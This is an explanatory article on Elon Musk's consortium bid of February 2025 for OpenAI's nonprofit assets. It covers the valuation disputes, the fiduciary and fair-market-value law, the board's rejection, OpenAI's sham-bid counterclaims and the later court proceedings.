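# Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit in February 2025

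## What did OpenAI's nonprofit own in early 2025, and why was its price in dispute?

On February 10, 2025, Elon Musk, his artificial intelligence company xAI and several investment firms offered $97.375 billion for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., a charity that controlled the business behind ChatGPT. The charity's board was planning to give up that control in exchange for shares in the business. The number of shares was unsettled because nobody could say with much confidence what the charity's holdings were worth.

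### The charity and the company beneath it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founding certificate, which OpenAI (2025) quotes in its later counterclaims against Musk, gives the nonprofit's purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Donors gave it $137 million in cash in its early years.

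By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to give that much, so the board set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and let investors and employees share in its profits up to a limit. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), the March 2019 announcement, called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Later investors would negotiate their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. Anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

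The nonprofit's board also controlled the company. Investors agreed in writing that the mission came ahead of their returns, and directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

That left the nonprofit with control of the business, a claim on its profits, and very little else. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* in late 2024 that the nonprofit had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022.

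The nonprofit's claim on profits had two parts. In 2019 it transferred assets to the new company in return for a capped stake, at a price based on an independent valuation. It also held the residual, meaning whatever remained once everyone had reached their caps. OpenAI's lawyers gave this account in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which told California's attorney general that the charity's assets were "principally" these two stakes. That description omits control of the company, but the lawyers were writing in May 2025, when OpenAI had just dropped the idea of giving up control and had no reason to put a value on it. In February, when Musk made his bid, OpenAI was still considering the idea.

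A hypothetical example shows why the residual is so hard to price. Suppose one investor puts $1 billion into a company that caps returns at ten times the investment. For simplicity, the investor takes the first $10 billion of profit and the charity takes everything after that. If the company earns $10 billion over its lifetime, the charity gets nothing, but if it earns $100 billion, the charity gets $90 billion.

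Suppose the chance of the big outcome is one in ten. The charity's claim is then worth a tenth of $90 billion, or $9 billion. An optimist who puts the chance at two in ten would value the claim at $18 billion, and a pessimist who puts it at one in a hundred would value it at $0.9 billion. Their valuations differ by a factor of twenty, but both would value the investor's stake at $10 billion, because the investor collects that much either way.

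OpenAI's real caps were even harder to value because outsiders did not know them. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects the public evidence. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Press reports said the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years, and each increase reduces the charity's share.

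### The plan of December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with ordinary shares whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose (OpenAI, 2024, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*). The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer control it. The nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. In exchange for its existing interest, it would receive PBC shares at a "fair valuation" determined by independent financial advisers.

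Musk calls this a conversion of a charity into a business. OpenAI disputes the word, on the ground that the nonprofit would go on existing and would own part of the PBC. (The plan did not survive in this form. After pressure from two attorneys general, as the Delaware Department of Justice recounts in *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), OpenAI moved to a different version, which Delaware cleared that October.)

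OpenAI said it needed to change its structure to raise capital. It argued that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity, and that a capped share of profits was unfamiliar to them and to new employees. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, the contracts required OpenAI to repay that money with 9% interest if it did not change its structure within two years. The board was therefore weighing what the charity should get for its control while the business faced this deadline.

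OpenAI's valuation was also rising quickly. *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by early February 2025 the company was in talks to raise up to $40 billion at a valuation of up to $300 billion. CNBC's sources said the Japanese investor SoftBank was close to investing the $40 billion at a valuation of $260 billion. Press reports in late 2024 had put the nonprofit's planned stake at around $37.5 billion, which is 24% of a company worth $157 billion but 12.5% of one worth $300 billion. A sum that seemed defensible in October could therefore seem too low by February, unless the nonprofit's advisers were negotiating a percentage instead. OpenAI had not published either figure.

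### What the profits and the control might be worth

Chan Loui had heard figures from $37 billion to $80 billion for the nonprofit's stake, the upper one being about half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation. There is some basis for using half, because the nonprofit's tax filing listed no "controlled entities" in the tax code's sense. Chan Loui took this to mean that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than 50% of future profits, which would make its share worth at most $78.5 billion if profits alone determined it. But that calculation treats all profits as equally likely to arrive, and the residual, the profit left after investors reach their caps, comes last. Chan Loui pointed out that Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion, could alone collect $1 trillion at a cap of 100 times before the nonprofit received any of the residual.

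Wiblin drew the opposite conclusion from the same structure. If OpenAI has a 99% chance of paying the charity nothing and a 1% chance of paying it $100 trillion, the charity's claim is worth $1 trillion today. The numbers are illustrative, but the logic is sound, and OpenAI can't easily dismiss it because the company itself has talked of "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors. Transformer reported that even valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

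Chan Loui also thought the investors would not have asked to remove the caps unless they expected that their returns might reach them. The request does suggest this, but less strongly than it seems to, because investors might also want ordinary shares for the reason OpenAI gave, that they are easier to understand and sell.

The nonprofit also controlled OpenAI, and buyers usually pay extra for the power to run a company, beyond the value of a share in its profits. This extra is called the control premium. Wiblin put the usual range at 20% to 40%, and 40% on a $37.5 billion stake would add $15 billion. He suspected that control of OpenAI would sell for much more than control of a furniture company. The nonprofit's board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft would lose its rights to new technology.

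Lawyers disagreed about whether a buyer had to pay the nonprofit separately for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require it. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz believed that the nonprofit was owed for everything of value it lost, including control. Chan Loui also believed that the nonprofit's own counsel accepted a premium in principle and that only the amount was unsettled.

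Using the $157 billion valuation to price the charity's share was also circular. Investors who paid that price had a right to their money back if the restructuring failed, so the valuation already depended partly on the charity giving up control. Wiblin thought the charity was owed a share of the more valuable company that would exist without its control, rather than of the company as it stood. One could reply that the charity's control was never worth much in cash if it kept capital away, but the charity was not set up to maximize cash, and Chan Loui doubted that any sum could replace a position from which it could steer the technology.

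### The fair-market-value rule and the two attorneys general

US tax law requires money and assets donated to a tax-exempt organization to stay in the charitable sector. When a charity becomes a business, the business generally has to pay another charity the fair market value of the assets. Fortune (2024) reported that some experts thought OpenAI's nonprofit would be owed fair market value for anything it transferred to its for-profit subsidiaries, even if the nonprofit continued to exist. Wiblin explained the reason for such payments by listing who would lose if OpenAI became an ordinary company overnight and paid nothing: the public and the tax system, the donors, and the researchers who had joined because OpenAI promised them it would not be run for profit.

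Fair market value is the price a willing and informed buyer would pay a willing and informed seller who is independent of the buyer. OpenAI's situation fit this definition poorly because the nonprofit was dealing with its own subsidiary and that subsidiary's investors, and Altman was both a director of the nonprofit and chief executive of the business. Most of the other directors were independent in that they held no equity, and the company promised to use outside valuers. But Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit had a part-time board and $19 million in the bank, while the company on the other side was valued at $157 billion.

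State attorneys general are responsible for holding a charity's directors to account if they sell its assets too cheaply, because a charity has no shareholders who could sue. OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated in Delaware, so that state's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, oversees how its board governs. In late December 2024, she told the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit that she was reviewing the restructuring to decide whether it served the public interest and whether the price was fair.

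California, where OpenAI is based and has most of its assets, oversees those assets. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, could sue the directors if they failed the nonprofit, or try to block a deal because the price was too low. California's Corporations Code section 5913 also requires nonprofits to give the attorney general 20 days' notice before disposing of substantially all their assets. In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers chose not to argue over how far California's rules apply to a Delaware corporation. Meta, a competitor, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 urging him to stop the restructuring. It was unclear how forcefully either attorney general's office would act. Horwitz told Transformer that the law "has a way of getting weak" when "you're talking about numbers like $150 billion."

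The rule sets a minimum price if the charity's assets pass into private hands, but it does not require the charity to sell. Directors of a charity owe their fiduciary duty, the legal duty of care and loyalty, to its purpose, so they may turn down the highest bidder if they think that bidder would serve the purpose badly.

### Musk's lawsuit and the call for an auction

Musk was co-chair of the nonprofit's board and one of its main donors. His lawyer puts his contributions at about $45 million, which fits OpenAI's statement that he gave less than a third of the $137 million in donations. In 2017 the founders fell out over who would run a future for-profit arm. Emails released by OpenAI show that Musk wanted to be chief executive and that two other founders thought he would hold too much power. He left the board in February 2018 and founded xAI, a direct competitor, in 2023.

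Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. His central complaint is that OpenAI betrayed the charitable aims for which he gave his money. On November 29, 2024 he asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked the restructuring while the case ran.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Musk's request for an injunction on February 4, 2025, six days before the bid. *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) reports that she called his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch" and described the case as "billionaires vs. billionaires". She also asked why he had given so much money on a handshake. But she found it "plausible" that his allegations were true, and said she would let the case go to trial. She refused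 the injunction a month later.

While the request was pending, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware on January 7, 2025. He argued that their offices had to make sure the charity received at least fair market value, and so "we assume you will provide a process for competitive bidding", as quoted in AP News' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (2025). He said he was writing for large AI investors who wanted to take part, according to the Financial Times' *Musk calls on California and Delaware to force auction of OpenAI stake*, and he presented an auction as the only way to get the charity full value.

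The reasoning has some force, because if fair market value is what an informed, independent buyer would pay, real bids from such buyers are better evidence of it than an estimate from advisers hired by the seller. Wiblin had suggested the same idea to Chan Loui weeks earlier as a way of thinking about the price. She found it interesting but noted that OpenAI was not for sale, and doubted that Microsoft would allow it. Wiblin himself saw that OpenAI's plan would spread the shares among many holders, perhaps none of them with control, so what a single buyer would pay for control might be the wrong comparison. The duty to secure a fair price also does not by itself require an auction, so Toberoff's argument for one relied on a further assumption.

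An OpenAI spokesperson responded, "Elon is engaging in lawfare," according to the Reuters article *Musk asks state AGs to auction OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring*. A person familiar with the company's thinking said it had no plans for an auction. Toberoff sent OpenAI's board a bid five weeks after his letter, with no auction under way.

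## What did the consortium offer, and how did OpenAI answer?

The bid was a four-page letter of intent, a document that proposes the terms of a deal and leaves the parties' obligations to a later contract. Toberoff (2025) proposed, on behalf of "a consortium of investors", to buy all the assets of OpenAI, Inc. for about $97.375 billion. OpenAI's board rejected the proposal four days later.

### The buyers and the assets

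Toberoff named seven buyers: xAI, Baron Capital, Valor, Atreides, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital and Eight Partners VC. Emanuel Capital is Ari Emanuel's fund. SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025) identifies him as chief executive of the talent agency Endeavor. Eight Partners VC is Joe Lonsdale's venture capital firm, better known as 8VC. The list ended with "and others", whom OpenAI still described as unidentified two months later. Musk was not on the list, and the letter contained no breakdown of how much each buyer would pay.

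The consortium bid for the charity's assets because nobody can buy the charity itself. In *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025), UCLA law professor Jill Horwitz explained that only another nonprofit can own OpenAI, Inc., but that its board may sell its assets, just as many nonprofit hospitals have sold theirs to for-profit chains. After a sale, the charity would still exist, with the same directors and $97 billion in cash, which it would have to spend on its mission. Michael Wyland, a consultant on nonprofit governance, added that Musk would control the charity's board only if the sale contract gave him that power.

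The charity had only two employees, according to *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025), and the buyers would be paying for its control of the business and its claim on the profits. Toberoff wrote that, in valuing the charity, the buyers had assumed OpenAI's public statements about its "ownership and complete control" of its for-profit companies were true. If that control proved weaker than OpenAI had said, the buyers would have a reason to pay less.

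The BBC's *'We are not for sale,' ChatGPT boss says after Musk bid* pointed out that $97.4 billion was much lower than OpenAI's $157 billion valuation. But the consortium was bidding only for the charity's interest in the business, while the valuation covered everyone's, including Microsoft's and the employees'.

### What the letter bound anyone to do

In the letter, the buyers wrote that they "would expect" to pay approximately $97.375 billion, based on a "limited review of selected financial and other information", and that they "anticipated" paying all of it in cash. The letter did not oblige them to pay anything. The final price would depend on a contract the two sides had yet to negotiate and on any approvals the sale needed.

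The consortium also wrote that it would not make the purchase conditional on borrowing from outside lenders. The buyers therefore could not have backed out on the ground that a bank had refused them a loan. This is a useful assurance to a seller, but it is different from showing that the money exists, and the letter came with no bank statement or signed commitment from an investor. (Whether the group could have raised the money is a question for the next section.)

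The buyers could withdraw on much broader grounds if they disliked anything they found in due diligence, the inspection a buyer makes before committing to a purchase. The results had to satisfy the buyer "in its sole discretion". They wanted an audit, a legal and tax review, long discussions with management and a close look at OpenAI's financial projections, especially what was driving its revenue growth. OpenAI would have had to open its books, records and facilities on reasonable notice and make staff available on request.

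These requests are routine for an ordinary investor, but xAI competes with OpenAI and could benefit from seeing its projections even if it never bought anything. The letter has no confidentiality clause. Companies usually sign a separate confidentiality agreement before they share financial records, and OpenAI could have insisted on one.

If OpenAI had countersigned the letter, it would have had to open its books to the buyers and make reasonable efforts to keep running the business in the ordinary way. The second duty might have caused arguments over a restructuring or a $40 billion fundraising round. OpenAI would also have agreed to settle disputes over the letter under Texas law and in Texas courts, although Musk's lawsuit was in California. The buyers would have accepted the same courts and paid their own expenses, but they would not have had to buy. They expected to close the deal within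 30 days of finishing their inspection.

This is lopsided, though not unusually so for a letter of intent, since a buyer who has not seen the books has good reason to avoid commitments. The letter also left OpenAI free to talk to other bidders and to walk away without paying a fee.

It is unclear who signed the letter for the buyers. Mathews (2025) reports in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* that Musk did, and OpenAI's counterclaims describe the letter as signed on behalf of Baron's fund. But in the copy in the court file, the buyers' signature blocks contain only the placeholder "[BUYER]". Who signed matters little, because a signature would not have obliged any of the buyers to complete the purchase.

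OpenAI never signed the letter, so its duties under it never began. The proposal would expire on May 10, 2025, or sooner if the parties signed a full contract or agreed in writing to stop, or if OpenAI declined in writing to negotiate. The board did not have to reply by May 10, though Mathews described that date as a deadline for OpenAI to accept or refuse.

### February 10 and 11: the announcement and Altman's replies

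The Wall Street Journal first reported the bid on Monday, February 10. OpenAI alleges that Toberoff gave the newspaper the letter before the board received it. In a statement to the Journal, Musk said it was time for OpenAI to return to being "the open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was". According to AP News, Toberoff said the group wanted to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit research lab.

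The letter contained no promise about open-source software, safety or nonprofit status. A later contract could have included them, but the board had only the letter to judge. It is also hard to see how investment firms could earn a return on $97 billion put into a nonprofit research lab.

The Journal quoted Toberoff as saying that the investors were "prepared to match or exceed" any higher bid. In the BBC's version, they were only "prepared to consider matching or exceeding" one. The letter includes neither commitment. Toberoff argued that if the board meant to make OpenAI a fully for-profit company, it had to pay the charity fairly for losing control of "the most transformative technology of our time".

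Altman answered the same day on X, the social network Musk had bought when it was called Twitter. He wrote "no thank you" and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the consortium's figure. Musk replied "swindler" and called him "Scam Altman" in a reply to another user, according to NBC New York's *OpenAI rejects Musk's takeover offer*.

Nolan, relying on a report in The Information, writes that Altman also sent OpenAI's staff a memo. It said the board intended to make clear that it had no interest in the "supposed 'bid'", which Altman considered contrary to OpenAI's mission. The Independent's *Sam Altman enrages Elon Musk with mocking counter-offer for X* dates the memo to Monday. If that is right, Altman predicted the board's decision on the day the bid became public.

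On Tuesday Altman was in Paris for an international AI summit. Asked on stage whether OpenAI was for sale, he said "no". He told Sky News that Musk was not a "serious person", and told Bloomberg that Musk was "probably just trying to slow us down". He gave his fullest answer in Axios' *OpenAI is not for sale, CEO Sam Altman says* (2025), calling Musk a competitor who could not beat OpenAI in the market and was trying to buy it "with total disregard for the mission". He also told Axios that the board had not yet settled on a valuation, so OpenAI had no price of its own to compare with Musk's.

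On Tuesday it was unclear whether the board had received the letter. Ghaffary's *Elon Musk's bid to control OpenAI complicates for-profit transition* reports that Larry Summers, a director and former US Treasury secretary, said he had received no formal approach from Musk's side. Toberoff replied that he had emailed the letter to two of OpenAI's outside lawyers on Monday and could not control whether Altman passed it on to the other directors. A person close to OpenAI said the outside lawyers had not received it. Summers was more careful than Altman and said the board would respond "if and when" it received an offer.

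### February 12: two court filings

OpenAI had the letter by Wednesday, because its lawyers filed it as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had not yet ruled on Musk's request to block the restructuring, and OpenAI argued that the bid undermined that request. Musk had told the court that OpenAI's assets could not be "transferred away" for "private gain", but he was now proposing to transfer all of them to his own company and a group of private investors. Ukrainska Pravda's *Musk's offer to acquire OpenAI contradicts his court claims* (2025) quotes OpenAI's lawyers as writing, "Out of court, those constraints evidently do not apply".

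Musk's lawyers replied the same day in their own filing. They called the bid a "serious offer" but said Musk would withdraw it if the board agreed to "take the 'for sale' sign off its assets by halting its conversion". Otherwise, they wrote, the charity had to receive what an "arms-length buyer" would pay, according to The Hill's *Musk will drop OpenAI offer if it remains a nonprofit* (2025).

The Washington Times (2025) quoted the "serious offer" sentence without its opening words, which change its meaning. Xinhua's *Elon Musk to withdraw bid for OpenAI* (2025) gives a fuller quotation, which begins with the condition "Should ... the charity's assets proceed to sale". So Musk's position was that the charity should keep its assets, but should get a full price if it did sell them. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, and opposing a sale is consistent with bidding in case one happens.

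I think this answers only part of OpenAI's objection, however.

If the assets have to stay in a charitable trust, as Musk's lawsuit claims, then selling them to xAI and its partners would break that trust at any price, because the charity would be left with cash instead of the technology. The bid fits better with a narrower complaint that OpenAI was giving up the assets too cheaply.

OpenAI's argument that selling control to Musk's investors would be a transfer for private gain could also apply to its own plan to restructure, which would move control from the charity to a company with private shareholders. OpenAI answered that the new PBC would have the same mission as the charity.

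### February 14: the board's refusal

On Friday the board rejected the bid unanimously. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said in a statement that the board had turned down "Mr. Musk's latest attempt to disrupt his competition" (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*). Taylor added that any reorganization would strengthen the nonprofit.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt sent Toberoff a short letter the same day, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer* quotes at length. Savitt wrote that Musk's court filing had added "new material conditions", which made it apparent that the bid was "in fact not a bid at all". He also wrote that the proposal, "even as first presented", was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission.

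The argument about new conditions is the weaker of the two. The buyers had never committed to buying, so the filing took little away from their offer. And if OpenAI gave up the restructuring and kept its assets, Musk would have no sale to withdraw from. But the filing did tie the bid to the lawsuit, since Musk was offering to drop the bid in exchange for much of what he wanted from the court.

The mission argument did not depend on the filing and would have been enough by itself. Savitt did not explain in that passage why the sale would harm the mission. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI correctly complained that the consortium's letter "did not so much as acknowledge" the mission.

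Savitt's letter was also a written refusal, and under the consortium's own terms a written refusal ended the proposal.

### Could the board refuse the highest price?

Most of the lawyers reporters consulted that week thought OpenAI's board could reject the bid. Joel Fleming, a securities litigator, told CNBC that even directors of an ordinary company typically face no legal exposure for a "just say no" response to a takeover offer, and he saw even less risk for directors of a nonprofit. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Bloomberg that the board was "on perfectly solid footing to say no". Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, said the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission, and that it was not up to a competitor to decide what served it.

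Directors have a duty to the mission, but they still cannot ignore an offer. Rose Chan Loui told Goldman that an organization that has said it is considering a sale must at least consider unsolicited outside bids. After the rejection, Toberoff similarly said the directors had to consider the bid in good faith on the charity's behalf. He complained that Altman and Taylor had rejected it while saying they had not received it.

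OpenAI said in its counterclaims that the directors met to discuss the letter, commissioned legal and financial analyses of its terms and heard from senior employees. If this is accurate, the board probably did enough, given how little the buyers had committed to. But OpenAI was claiming the cost of that review as damages, so it had a reason to emphasize the work involved. In the same passage, it wrote that it had recognized the bid as a "feint", and Altman's memo also suggests that the outcome was never much in doubt.

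Toberoff's more serious charge was that OpenAI's assets were for sale after all, and that the directors were selling them to insiders for a fraction of Musk's offer. In a statement quoted by Ghaffary, he had already warned that "a sweetheart deal between insiders does not serve the public interest".

If a charity owns a hospital and a rival offers $100 million for it, the directors can easily defend refusing because they want to go on running it themselves. If they then transfer the hospital to a company run by one of the directors for $40 million, they have to explain why that is worth giving up $60 million. They may still be right if that company would treat many more poor patients than the rival would.

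OpenAI's position in February 2025 was closer to the second case than "not for sale" suggests, because the December plan would end the charity's control of the company, which was run by Altman, one of the charity's directors. The charity would lose control under both that plan and Musk's bid, so the board could not reject the bid for that reason alone. To reject it, the board had to believe that the mission would be safer with the PBC than with a consortium led by a competitor.

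That belief is reasonable. The PBC would have a legal duty to weigh a public purpose, and the charity would share in its growth, while the consortium had made no written promise about the mission. Still, $97 billion in cash would have made OpenAI, Inc. one of the richest charities in the world, able to fund AI safety research or spread the benefits of AI. A board that took the mission seriously would have had to compare the cash offer with the PBC plan.

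The evidence did not support Toberoff's claim that the directors were enriching themselves. Most of them held no equity in OpenAI, and Altman had said in May 2024 that he held none either. Toberoff also could not know that the charity would receive a fraction of Musk's price. A person familiar with the talks told Ghaffary that OpenAI had discussed giving the nonprofit around 25% of the restructured company, which would be worth about $75 billion at the $300 billion valuation investors were then discussing. The board had not yet agreed to the percentage or the price, so it could refuse Musk's offer on February 14 without saying what it would accept instead.

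## Was the offer serious?

On April 9, 2025, two months after its board refused the bid, OpenAI filed counterclaims in Musk's lawsuit against it, accusing Musk and xAI of making a "sham bid" to hurt a competitor. Musk's lawyers had told the same court in February that the offer was serious.

Whether the offer was serious depends on whether the buyers could have paid $97.375 billion and wanted to. There is little evidence that they could have paid, and the only investor commitment with a known amount is $5 million. The evidence about what they wanted is mixed. Private texts show Musk looking for partners a week before the bid, but he and his money manager later described aims that did not require owning OpenAI.

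### OpenAI's allegations

OpenAI brought two claims. The first, under California's unfair competition law, is that Musk and xAI used the bid to deceive the public, pretending to want the charity's assets when they really wanted to disrupt a rival. The second is that they interfered with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. The second claim requires conduct that was wrongful for some reason beyond the interference itself. OpenAI relies on the first claim to show this, so the second would probably fail if the first did.

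These are one party's allegations, in a filing that also asks for damages, and they vary a lot in strength.

The strongest reason to doubt the offer is that the buyers gave no evidence of financing. In late March 2025, xAI announced that it had acquired X and was now worth $80 billion. xAI, the lead company in the bid, was therefore worth less than the price and could have paid only a fraction of it in cash on its own. Musk is the world's richest man and might have raised a great deal by selling shares or borrowing against them, but he had not promised to pay any of the price himself.

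OpenAI's main evidence about the other buyers is a CNBC interview with Ron Baron, a longtime investor in Musk's companies whose firm was listed as a buyer. According to OpenAI, Baron became flustered when asked about the bid and admitted that he had done very little work on it and had committed only $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. He first described the $5 million as his own money.

OpenAI also says Baron suggested that the bid was pitched to him as a way to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI. If he meant that, it weakens the case that the offer was serious, because one of the buyers was describing the bid as a way to inspect a competitor. But OpenAI quotes only a few of his words, and they are ambiguous. Lawyers use "discovery" for the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, while an investor might use it loosely for due diligence, which any real buyer would want. OpenAI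 adds that the pitch came "plainly" from Musk, but this is a guess, and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, later testified that he had called the investors himself.

The complaint that nobody had done due diligence beforehand is weaker. Outsiders can't inspect a private company's books without its permission, and the letter asked for that permission. OpenAI makes a better point about the price. The buyers wrote that they had based it partly on OpenAI's financial "projections", but OpenAI says it had never published any projections or given them to the buyers. They might have used figures from the press, but then they were offering nearly $100 billion based partly on numbers they could not check.

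OpenAI says the $97.4 billion price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*, and notes that Musk has taken names for SpaceX craft from Banks's books. It credits the observation to a column in The Guardian. The obvious problem with this theory is that the letter gave the price as $97.375 billion, and someone who wanted to make the joke could have written $97.4 billion.

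OpenAI also cites the buyers' ties to Musk and the publicity as evidence that the offer wasn't serious. It calls the investors "close confederates" of Musk, some with large stakes in Tesla, SpaceX and his other companies. They may have joined as a favor, though people usually raise money from investors they know. OpenAI alleges that Toberoff leaked the letter to The Wall Street Journal while the directors were considering the restructuring and the company was raising money. It also alleges that in January Musk privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank.

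The publicity shows that Musk's side wanted attention, but serious bidders also use the press to put pressure on a company's board. The Stargate allegation, if true, is stronger evidence that the offer wasn't serious, because it would show Musk trying to cut off OpenAI's funding only weeks before the bid.

OpenAI is least specific about the harm it suffered. The losses it identifies are advisers' fees and staff time. It names no investor, employee or customer that it lost because of the bid, and says only that its cost of capital "may ultimately" rise.

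### Musk's texts to Mark Zuckerberg

On February 3, 2025, a week before the bid, Musk texted Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, to ask about bidding for OpenAI together. The texts became public in March 2026.

Musk's approach to Meta is some of the better evidence that he wanted to buy something. His message was private, so it was not a publicity stunt, and Meta was rich enough to supply a meaningful part of the price. If he had planned only to make an announcement, he would have had less reason to look for a partner of that size.

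But the texts would also make sense if Musk mainly wanted to obstruct OpenAI. Meta competes with OpenAI too, and in December 2024 it had asked California's attorney general to stop the restructuring. Zuckerberg might therefore have been a natural ally either in acquiring OpenAI's technology or in hindering the restructuring. Neither he nor Meta signed the letter of intent. Approaching a possible partner also shows little about how much Musk himself was willing to pay, or whether he would have completed a purchase after examining OpenAI's finances.

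OpenAI wrote in its counterclaims that after the court hearing on February 4, Musk "turned immediately to other means" without waiting for a ruling. The texts show that he was already looking for partners the day before the hearing, so the bid was not simply a reaction to how it went. This timing does not help Musk much, though, because it means he was already trying to assemble a private group to buy the charity's assets when his lawyers asked the judge to stop those assets from passing into private hands.

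### The rulings of March and August 2025

On March 4, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring. OpenAI had argued that the bid contradicted Musk's request, but her reason did not depend on the bid. Musk had to show that he was likely to win, and he could not because it was a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient. She also saw evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

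The bid became a separate legal issue once OpenAI filed its counterclaims. Musk asked the judge to dismiss or at least delay them, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). She refused on August 12. In the same order, The American Bazaar reports, she dismissed the claims Musk had rewritten after an earlier ruling and did not allow him to rewrite them again.

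One obstacle for OpenAI was California's litigation privilege, which protects people from most civil claims over what they say in connection with a lawsuit. The bid had some connection with Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, since his litigation lawyer had sent it while the case was pending.

The judge decided that the privilege did not cover what Musk's side had told the media about the bid, because this publicity was too far removed from advocacy in court (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). This seems right, because a newspaper story about a $97.4 billion offer is not addressed to a judge and does nothing to prove a claim. The ruling also explains why OpenAI's allegation about The Wall Street Journal mattered. Both counterclaims survived on the basis that Musk had shared the letter publicly, according to Swift's *Musk suffers setback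 in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (2025).

The ruling left open whether the bid was a sham. Because Musk had asked the judge to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, she had to assume that the alleged facts were true and decide whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The Hill reports that she found the counterclaims "sufficient" to go forward, which means that OpenAI could sue Musk if he never meant to buy the assets. Both sides could present evidence later about whether he did.

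### What witnesses said about the bid in 2026

The trial of Musk's claims began in Oakland in late April 2026. On April 30, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned Musk about the bid, including the texts to Zuckerberg. Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* describes Musk as "cagey" in his replies. Musk said Altman and Brockman "were trying to steal a charity, and we were trying to stop them."

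On that account, the bid was a way to block OpenAI's plan. The answer doesn't rule out a real intention to buy, because buying the assets first would also block their transfer. But it fits with the offer Musk's lawyers made in February 2025 to withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted the restructuring.

Birchall testified next and gave a different reason. He said Altman was "on both sides of the table", negotiating for the charity and for the company that would benefit if the charity accepted too little, so the group wanted to "create a market bid" that California's attorney general would have to take into account. The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman* reports that the judge struck this answer from the record because Musk's lawyers had not shown how Birchall knew it. The lawyers then questioned him on the subject again, step by step.

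OpenAI's lawyer Bradley Wilson asked the judge to strike all of Birchall's testimony about the bid, because Birchall seemed to have learned what he knew from lawyers. The judge sent the jury home early and began questioning Birchall herself.

His answers supported much of what OpenAI had alleged about the money. He said he had called each prospective investor but had discussed no figure with them except the total price. He said he got that figure from the legal team, not from Musk, and did not remember who had chosen it. He could not recall anyone other than Toberoff producing an analysis to support it. As far as he knew, nobody in the group had documents from inside OpenAI. He also said he did not remember discussing the bid with Musk.

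Gonzalez Rogers said she was struggling to understand how Birchall could talk to people about raising that much money and remember so little. When he explained that the investors had longstanding relationships with Musk's side, she said he must have been very convincing then, and added, "You're not very convincing today."

Some of this may have an innocent explanation. Birchall said he passed the investors on to lawyers after his calls, so the lawyers might have discussed how much each would contribute. But Birchall manages Musk's fortune, and would presumably have had to help find the cash if Musk were covering most of the price. It is hard to believe they had a plan for that if Birchall could not remember a single conversation with Musk about it.

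Birchall told the judge that the bid was "strictly a business deal" and that no lawyer had told him it was part of the litigation. Yet when OpenAI questioned Musk about it under oath before the trial, his lawyer Steven Molo repeatedly objected that the communications were privileged. That privilege protects confidential legal advice, not ordinary business negotiations. According to The Verge, discovery into the bid was also blocked when OpenAI went into the trial. This is one reason so little is known about the financing.

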